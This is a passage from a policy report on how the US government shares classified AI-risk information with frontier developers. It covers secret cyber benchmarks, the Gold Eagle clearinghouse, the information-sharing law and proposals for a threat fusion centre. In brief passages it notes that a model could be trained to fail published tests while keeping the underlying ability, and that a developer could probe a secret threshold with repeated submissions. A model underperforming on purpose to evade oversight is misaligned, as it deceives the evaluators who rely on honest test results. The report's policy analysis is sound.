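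Classification law gives the government little power over such a discovery, because a mathematical result that company staff obtain with their own model is neither government information nor nuclear weapons data. No published account mentions officials classifying the findings. Officials seem to have relied on persuasion, which works only while a company wants to cooperate.

A pause would have left developers knowing less about their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models before release to learn their cryptographic abilities. If they stopped, they might unknowingly release a model that could break a cipher. Both companies have also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A small team coordinating with the NSA could continue the tests, but its members might not be free to tell the engineers who build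 those safeguards what to look for. Without those details, the engineers may have to block a wide range of ordinary mathematics to be safe.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for the framework. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, but replacing a cipher throughout the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have hurried their own replacement and still expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Until the weak algorithm is replaced, naming it would tell attackers where to concentrate. VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the research, and that the companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power, although they had not done so. His account is more alarming than the joint statement but does not contradict it.

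The secrecy confused the public. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but a notice it issued that day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) quotes both statements and notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. Neither the government nor the companies explained whether the weaknesses broke any standard or only made its mathematics look less secure. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes how, without an explanation, people online spread rumours that banks might be days from disaster.

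Organisations could still act on the warning without knowing what was wrong, because the advice was to move to the post-quantum standards whatever the weakness was. That advice does not help other AI developers, who need to know which algorithm to test before they can check whether their own models have found the same weakness. Google is the only company besides these two that VandeHei mentions as having reported progress of this kind.

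The NSA is in an awkward position because it breaks other countries' codes and also helps protect American ones. A weakness that endangers the public might also be useful to its own analysts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it sought secrecy to protect the public or to exploit the weakness itself. In this case it issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which suggests that it put defence first.

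### What a developer learns from a secret result

Designating a model as covered means only that it is capable enough for the government to want to see it first, not that it has failed a test. The order does not require any safeguard because of the designation. A developer that knows only that its model was designated therefore has no list of faults to correct.

It can still compare the designation with its own tests.

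| Developer's own tests | Government's decision | What the developer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Weak abilities | Not covered | The tests agree, though both may have missed the same thing |
| Weak abilities | Covered | Its own tests missed something, or the government is wrong |
| Strong abilities | Covered | The tests agree, but it does not know which ability caused concern |
| Strong abilities | Not covered | The government's threshold is higher, or its test missed something |

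The second row is the most valuable because a developer that thought its model harmless would learn that it might not be, and could look harder, use better tools or ask for help. But the developer would not know where to look, because a model that exploits an unfamiliar kind of flaw would get the same answer as one that merely works faster than expected.

In the fourth row, the developer may be wrongly reassured. When Claude Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's simulated industrial network, the institute explained why, so readers knew not to be reassured. If officials shared only their decision after a classified test, the developer would not get that warning. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the framework on similar grounds, arguing that a hidden evaluation does not help a developer tell whether a problem comes from an implementation mistake or from something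 nobody could have foreseen.

A company can learn more about a secret threshold from repeated results than from a single one. Suppose it has its own cyber test, scored out of 100, that ranks models in the same order as the government's. If a model that scores 60 is not covered and one that scores 76 is, the threshold lies within that 16-point range. Submitting a third model that scores 68 cuts the range to 8 points. After *n* such submissions, each scoring at the midpoint of the remaining range, the range is 16 ÷ 2ⁿ points. Four would therefore narrow it to one point, even if the company never saw the government's test questions.

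Real tests do not match this closely, as GPT-5.6 Sol's very different results with Irregular and UK AISI showed. But a company that submits many models will still learn roughly where the threshold is, while one that submits a single model each year will not. The agencies could protect the secret by limiting submissions of unfinished models, but this would make it harder for developers to find out early whether a model is covered, which is one purpose of the framework.

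Sharing "as appropriate" could mean sharing much more than this. Officials might show the full results to a developer's cleared staff, or describe the abilities that worried them in a form that uncleared engineers are allowed to read. The order permits both but doesn't require officials to do either.

### Secret questions and secret rules

A published test soon stops working because later models may have seen the answers in training. A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could also train a model to fail the published tasks while keeping the underlying ability. Keeping the questions secret makes both much harder.

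Adversaries could also use the test. A foreign intelligence service that read it would learn which attack methods the NSA knows how to detect, and possibly some that the NSA uses. A state building its own hacking model could measure its progress against American standards and train the model on the tasks it failed. These are good reasons to classify the questions and the detailed results.

The reasons for keeping the test secret apply less strongly to the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold could keep a model just below it, or split a dangerous ability between two models. An honest developer could use the same knowledge to prepare safeguards and leave time for the review. Officials could perhaps describe publicly which abilities make a model covered and keep the exact score secret. SecureBio likewise describes its virology test publicly but keeps the questions private.

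The case for hiding the framework is even weaker, because spies would gain little from knowing how the government protects trade secrets or how a company applies to join. Forlini could not tell whether officials were withholding it for national security or because they did not want outsiders' comments. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

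The most immediate problem is that some companies know more than others. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The large developers have commented on a draft, attended the briefing or been through a review, so they have learned something about what officials want. A newcomer may spend a year building a model before discovering that it is covered. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that allied governments and independent researchers also have to guess at the government's criteria.

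Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested proceed. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but points to the administration's long fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to label a "supply chain risk". It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A company in Anthropic's position would want to know whether officials had based their decision on its model or its politics, and a public standard would give it a basis for challenging that decision.

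Even fair officials make mistakes. Other researchers found weak points in published biology tests by reading them, but nobody outside the agencies can read the NSA's benchmark. An error in it might last for years and affect every covered model.

### Independent assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Without outside validation, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch an error. The paper proposes a check that would keep the test classified.

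The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private organisations that do research for the government under long-term agreements. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the relevant agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess.

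Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine a cloud service before government officials authorise it. It accepts that another stage would add time and expense but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. The added time may be harder to manage than the expense, since the framework allows at most 30 days for access and a developer will not want to wait for two sets of testers to work one after the other.

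The proposed assessors would be independent of the AI companies but much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for several of these centres. An assessor might hesitate to tell such an important customer that its benchmark was badly designed. Congress could reduce the pressure by having the assessors report to its intelligence committees as well. A developer would still learn no more about its own result unless the assessors also had to write an explanation that uncleared engineers could use.

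The federation's second proposal, on trusted partners, needs much less secrecy. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A bank or a water company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it had met. Officials might still have to choose among many qualified applicants, so it would also be useful to publish the names of those they chose, except where doing so would reveal to attackers which operator had weak defences.

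## Which ways of sharing restricted information exist, and which are proposed?

Governments have mostly shared secrets with AI developers one company at a time, as the NNSA did with Anthropic. Several permanent channels also exist, but they carry mainly unclassified information about software flaws, hacking and ways to trick AI models. That information helps developers much more with cybersecurity than with nuclear sabotage or weapons. Specialists have therefore proposed permanent channels for classified information about attackers, but these would raise harder legal and political problems.

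### What frontier developers tell each other

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three categories of information that members can report: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

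The companies share the information in confidence, but it is not classified. Recipients may use it only for listed safety purposes, including designing evaluations. For example, if one company found that certain questions revealed dangerous chemical knowledge in its model, the others could test their own models with the same questions.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says it has also used its information-sharing agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity, which could serve either honest research or an attack. It credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures and describes no particular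 improvement.

The agreement might not cover a report about people who want to attack a power station, because the Forum uses "threats" to mean threats to AI models. The companies also cannot share knowledge that none of them has, such as how often real plots fail. A company can share what it has learned from a government if the government agrees, as Anthropic planned to do with its approach to detecting nuclear misuse.

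Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with other frontier developers first and is still exploring how to share information with governments.

### Power companies and banks

Other industries have exchanged warnings for much longer. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, and banks, power companies, hospitals and many others now have them. A member that suffers an attack reports it to its industry's centre, which can remove the member's name and warn the rest. The centres also pass government alerts to members and members' reports to the government. Most of this information is unclassified, but the centres limit who may see the more sensitive reports.

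Companies have kept these centres going for more than two decades, which suggests they find them useful. But it would be hard to measure how many attacks the warnings have prevented, because nobody knows which attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

An AI developer can join the information technology industry's information-sharing centre, but the electricity industry's centre exists mainly for power companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators suggested a centre for AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one in 2025. Such a centre could connect AI developers with other industries, but if it worked like the existing ones, it would deal mostly with hacking. Hersman also distinguishes these centres' work on cyber incidents from the handling of classified national security threats.

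The Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program comes closer to what a developer would need, because it lets private companies benefit from intelligence that most of their staff are not allowed to read. Participating utilities install sensors at the edge of their networks. The sensors send traffic data to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where cleared analysts compare it with classified information about hackers. In return, the utilities receive mostly unclassified warnings, though the programme also shares classified information with people cleared to see it. The participants serve most American electricity customers, though that doesn't measure how many attacks the programme has stopped.

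A similar programme for AI developers could compare suspicious conversations with what intelligence agencies know. A developer might send the agencies a description of someone's questions about one plant, and cleared analysts might reply that the pattern deserved a closer look. This would be harder than matching network traffic, because a question about reactor alarms may come from a student, whereas an internet address known to belong to a hacker is a fairly clear sign of trouble. The developer would also be giving the government information about users' private conversations.

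### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409, which also created the classified cyber benchmark, required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. According to the text in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates scans for software flaws so that they do not conflict, checks the flaws, and helps distribute fixes in order of urgency. Participation is voluntary. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive reports.

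K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes how Gold Eagle collects software flaws found by AI tools and sends selected ones to VINCE, an older online system where the finder and the software's maker can work on a fix before anyone publishes the flaw. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has run VINCE since 2020. As a federally funded research centre, the institute must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, which is supposed to make it safe for them to share secrets with it. But it must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the Defense Department, which companies may not expect when they submit a report to a Treasury-led programme.

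Neither the order nor the launch announcement gives a classification level for the reports. The administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates found no published rules on confidentiality or how officials would decide which flaws to fix first.

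Gold Eagle's launch announcement promised speed and scale "never seen before" but included no count of flaws found or fixed. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. Its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to report what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year, so its funding is also uncertain.

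Gold Eagle could help a developer check the results of its own cyber tests. If a model reports hundreds of apparent flaws in real software, the clearinghouse might confirm which are real and which someone had already found. But it was not designed to tell developers who the attackers are, and it does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear dangers.

| Channel | What moves | Direction | Classification | Evidence that it works |
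|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses in models, attacks on models, dangerous capabilities | Among six companies | Confidential but unclassified | The Forum's own account, without figures |
| Information sharing and analysis centres | Attacks and software flaws affecting one industry | Among members, and to and from the government | Mostly unclassified | Long use, which does not measure attacks prevented |
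| Energy Department programme | Network data from utilities, warnings from analysts | Both ways | Unclassified and classified | Wide participation, which does not measure attacks prevented |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and fixes | From finders, through the clearinghouse, to software makers and operators | Not announced | No figures at launch |

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that reports a weakness may worry that a customer will sue or that a journalist will obtain the report. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses many of these concerns for cyber threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another. A company that meets the Act's conditions is protected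 from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing. The public cannot obtain the information through a freedom of information request, and the company does not give up its legal privilege by sharing it.

The Act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that shared information during the gaps therefore ended up protected, but they could not have counted on that when they decided to share.

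The Act's current renewal expires on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

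Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer renewal and wants it to include a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A longer renewal is now more likely because the Democrats take control of the Senate next year and Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

It is less clear how much the protections affect what companies share. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the lack of a long-term extension had not changed sharing much, though it might have discouraged newcomers. Established members already have contracts and working relationships, while a new participant's lawyers may want to wait. Protection also doesn't guarantee participation, since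 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that use of the government's automated exchange of threat data had fallen sharply between 2020 and 2022, when the Act was fully in force.

The Act also predates modern AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share but would like Congress to extend them to newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, said uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

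The Act probably would not protect a developer that told the government about its model's skill with chemical weapons, because that skill is not a cyber threat. Even a report on a software flaw may not be protected. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending such a report through a university's system counts as sharing it with the federal government.

### Three proposals for classified information

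Hersman proposes the most complete new institution, an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared government and company specialists would work together. The government would contribute intelligence about attackers. Companies would report suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, and what their models can do. The centre would use this information to produce joint assessments, test models on classified material and advise on whether publishing certain research would help attackers. Hersman would begin with biology, because specialists broadly agree that the danger there is approaching and no comparable channel exists.

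*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes building on existing agencies. It recommends making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, the central federal hub for information about AI risks. ODNI would collect classified intelligence, while CAISI would contribute companies' reports and the results of outside evaluations. The combined reports would go mainly to agencies that defend computer networks, but ODNI would also send threat information to industry at suitable levels of secrecy.

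Rosen and Covino propose that CAISI negotiate access to models that companies use only internally. They believe that existing agreements cover only models meant for release, so CAISI may never test a company's most powerful system. They also want ODNI to define measurable signs that AI capabilities are approaching a dangerous level, and link them to government responses such as tighter export controls.

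CSET proposes that agencies share intelligence and practical experience with companies and continue their existing testing partnerships. It does not propose a new institution. CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories would use classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks, as the NNSA has done for nuclear risks. CSET accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it would reveal how an agency obtained it. But an agency could teach a company how to run a secure building or network without revealing any of that.

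| Proposal | Threat pathways | Test design | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman's fusion centre | Joint assessments, with less secret versions for uncleared staff | The centre would test models on classified material | Intelligence would help companies adjust their safeguards, but the centre would set no common threshold |
| Rosen and Covino's hub | Some intelligence for industry, more for government defenders | CAISI would also test internal models | Warning signs would trigger government responses |
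| CSET's sharing of expertise | Intelligence for companies' risk assessments where sources allow | Government laboratories would run tests with classified data | CAISI would publish guidance on intolerable risks |

All three would help most with threat pathways, but none would give companies the secret baseline. Hersman's centre could estimate the baseline and give companies a limit to work with, but that would go beyond the tasks she lists.

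Hersman's proposal could be combined with Rosen and Covino's. Hersman leaves open which agency would house the fusion centre, but she models its legal powers and oversight on the National Counterterrorism Center, which is itself part of ODNI. Rosen and Covino's hub could therefore house the fusion centre, with Hersman's rules governing what companies report and how the government may use it.

The administration has taken some steps in this direction. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service notes that this could include sharing information and testing systems together. Hersman objects that the memorandum concentrates on cybersecurity and leaves each partnership to be arranged separately. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence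 Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure organisations and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. His leadership would make it similar to the hub that Rosen and Covino want, but coordinating meetings with companies is much easier than giving them intelligence.

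### How to share a secret with people who may not read it

Hersman's centre would have to turn secret reports into information engineers can use. Its main tool would be the tear line, the part of an intelligence report written to be shared at a lower classification. The name comes from paper reports, where an official could tear off the lower part and hand it over.

Suppose an informant tells an agency that a group abandoned a plan to attack a reactor because it could not recruit anyone who worked there. The full report might give the group's name and the date, either of which could expose the informant. Below the tear line, the agency might write only that would-be attackers have had trouble finding insiders.

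This invented sentence would help a developer test whether its model makes it easier to identify or persuade a plant's employees. It would be less useful for scoring the test, because it does not explain which approach would work on a real employee. It would be almost useless for setting a threshold, because the developer would not know whether the sentence rested on one case or twenty, or how reliable the informant was.

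Officials may also make a tear line so general that it adds nothing to published research. A developer then cannot tell whether the full report contains important intelligence or very little. Hersman's cleared experts could help, since company specialists who had read the full report could ask for the detail their colleagues need. The report's writer may not know, for instance, that engineers care which language the attackers used to question a chatbot.

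For the most sensitive subjects, Hersman proposes one-time briefings, in which officials would tell someone a particular secret without giving them regular access to other secrets. A company's chief executive might receive one before deciding whether to release a model. This could be faster than clearing a whole team, but the executive could not fully explain the decision to the engineers or the board. The briefing would be much more useful if it came with a tear line, a less sensitive version that the executive could show them.

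Hersman also wants officials to lower the classification of reports automatically as time passes. This would suit information about some old plots and about defences that an operator has since changed, but not a weapon design or a report that could still endanger an informant.

### Clearances, foreign staff and leaks

Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and limited to US citizens. A developer could realistically get a small group cleared, but it would still need its foreign specialists to design many of the tests. Those specialists would have to work from tear lines, the versions of classified reports written for wider release, and their cleared colleagues could not correct their mistakes if doing so would reveal a secret.

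Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government would clear in advance and call on in an emergency. The experts would still have to wait for clearance, but they would do so before the emergency. Members might also have financial ties to a company they assess, especially those who know the newest models well because they helped build them. CSET's approach needs the fewest new clearances, since most of the classified testing would stay in government laboratories. But companies would learn less about why their models had failed, unless the laboratories wrote good explanations.

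Keeping the group small also limits leaks. If each reader independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking a report each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ for *n* readers, or about 2% for 20 readers and 86% for 2,000. The 0.1% is invented, and real readers are not equally careful, but the calculation shows why agencies resist sending detailed intelligence to every safety team.

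A fusion centre would be an especially attractive target for spies because it would hold intelligence about attackers alongside companies' reports on what their most capable models can do and how people get round the safeguards. Hersman therefore calls for separate compartments, so that even a cleared employee could see only part of the information. This would protect the centre but could also make it less useful, because analysts might fail to notice that a biological report and a cyber report described the same group.

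### Antitrust and export law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, so regulators may become suspicious when AI companies exchange private information. They have little reason to object if one company warns another about a jailbreak, but they would have more if companies agreed on a risk threshold and all delayed their new models because of it. Agreeing on thresholds is therefore the kind of cooperation with the most legal risk, although it would also do the most to make thresholds consistent.

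The 2015 Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* describes this as a way to encourage competitors to share. For other subjects, Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies as a precedent for well-designed sharing. She suggests that companies send information to the fusion centre instead of to each other, and that the centre combine it without naming them. However, there are so few frontier developers that a competitor may easily guess whose model a report describes.

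A government could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the threshold itself after consulting the companies. The companies would then follow an official limit instead of agreeing on one among themselves.

Export law is harder to overcome. Hersman observes that the risk of breaking it makes silence safer for a developer with a finding about weapons. A formal centre could prevent many accidental violations by keeping a list of people entitled to receive such findings, but it could not authorise a transfer that the law forbids. Hersman accepts that Congress may have to change the rules. CSET's plan causes fewer export problems where laboratories keep the dangerous details and send the company only general advice. Rosen and Covino address neither antitrust nor export law in their memo, although their hub would have to deal with export law whenever it sent technical threat information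 to companies with foreign staff.

### Will companies report things that could hurt them?

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that its own arrangement takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, which avoids one cause of this fear. Companies have some reason to worry about sharing information with the government. In June, officials made Anthropic take two models offline after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a kind of weakness that Forum members can also report to each other.

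Hersman proposes a firewall to stop agencies from punishing companies for what they report, together with legal protection for those that take part in good faith. That would encourage frank reports, but if the firewall protected every fact in a report, a company that had broken its safety policy could avoid a fine in California by reporting the breach to the fusion centre. A better rule would bar regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them investigate the same facts from other sources.

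The firewall would be hardest to maintain when a report revealed an immediate danger. Officials who learned that a model could help someone make a virus would face great pressure to stop its release, whatever they had promised the company. It might be more honest to let them act in a defined emergency and to promise only that a report would not lead to fines. Companies would also want the promise in a statute, since a president can withdraw an executive order at any time. The lapses of the 2015 Act show that a temporary statute may not be reliable either.

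The same problem affects outside researchers who report flaws to Gold Eagle. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. K&L Gates points out that a later administration can revise this policy, and that it does not prevent civil lawsuits or prosecutions under state law.

In addition to voluntary sharing, CSET wants Congress to require companies to publish critical safety information and to protect employees who reveal that a company has broken its commitments. These measures would help when a company has decided that silence is in its interest. They would do less to bring out early suspicions and near misses, because a company can comply with a reporting law without disclosing its doubts.

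### Small developers and ordinary users

A permanent channel could give large developers another advantage over small ones. The Forum's agreement began with six of the world's richest technology companies. Hersman proposes letting companies help run the fusion centre, encouraging them to contribute staff and money, and attracting them with relief from liability and export rules. A start-up that could not spare a specialist to take part might then compete against companies with better intelligence and fewer legal risks.

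Hersman wants the centre to be able to admit new companies. The centre could reduce the problem further by separating access to its information from its other benefits, so that any developer with a sufficiently capable model and adequate security could receive the tear lines, even if it contributed no staff. The government could pay for clearances at small companies, as it already pays for the analysis that protects larger ones. Companies with seats on the governing board should not decide which competitors may join.

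The proposals also affect people who have no say in them. A developer that reports suspicious users to an intelligence agency may be reporting innocent people, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs and keep the centre separate from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. But she would let companies submit high-risk prompts, and a prompt can reveal who wrote it even if it doesn't include a name. For example, someone who asks about the alarms at a particular plant and mentions working the night shift there would not be hard to find.

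Keeping the centre apart from the police is a drawback when a developer correctly suspects someone of preparing an attack, because the police need to know who that person is. The developer could report the person directly to the police, under the ordinary rules on disclosing customers' data, and send the centre only a description of the method. The centre could then warn other companies without keeping a list of suspects.

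Rosen and Covino give less detail about how ODNI would handle information from companies. Their hub would need rules at least as strict as Hersman's, because it would be at the centre of the intelligence agencies. Senator Paul's campaign against the 2015 Act suggests that such rules are also politically necessary. Whether or not Paul is right about social media, one senator's distrust of private contacts between officials and technology companies has held up a widely supported law for more than a year.

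### Sharing among allies

AI developers and attackers work across borders, so an American centre would miss part of the evidence. Hersman thinks a jointly run international institution would take too long to negotiate. She prefers a network that starts from existing links, such as those between CAISI and UK AISI, and could later include the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada and New Zealand). Rosen and Covino also recommend closer work with UK AISI, including joint evaluations and staff exchanges.

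Britain is the obvious first partner because it has a capable testing institute, its own nuclear weapons and a long intelligence relationship with the United States. But countries normally need the originator's permission before passing on shared intelligence, so a report that the United States gives Britain does not automatically reach a developer there. UK AISI might have to ask the US government before using an American report about attackers to advise Google DeepMind, even if DeepMind's American parent company had already received the tear line, the part of the report written for wider release.

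Governments may also restrict testers' access to models. In September, the White House asked for new models to be held back from British testers. If such requests became routine, Britain would be contributing intelligence about attackers without being able to check promptly how the newest models could help them.

Other allies would receive much less. France has nuclear weapons and a leading AI developer, Mistral, but does not belong to the Five Eyes. Hersman acknowledges that the United States and Britain know far more than most other countries, and expects the gap to grow because few foreigners have access to the most capable models. Unclassified tear lines could reach these countries sooner than a new intelligence treaty, if export law allowed it. CSET adds that too much secrecy about AI may cause mistrust and misunderstanding abroad. An ally that receives a warning without the model or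 the evidence may reasonably wonder whether the United States is protecting the public or its own companies.
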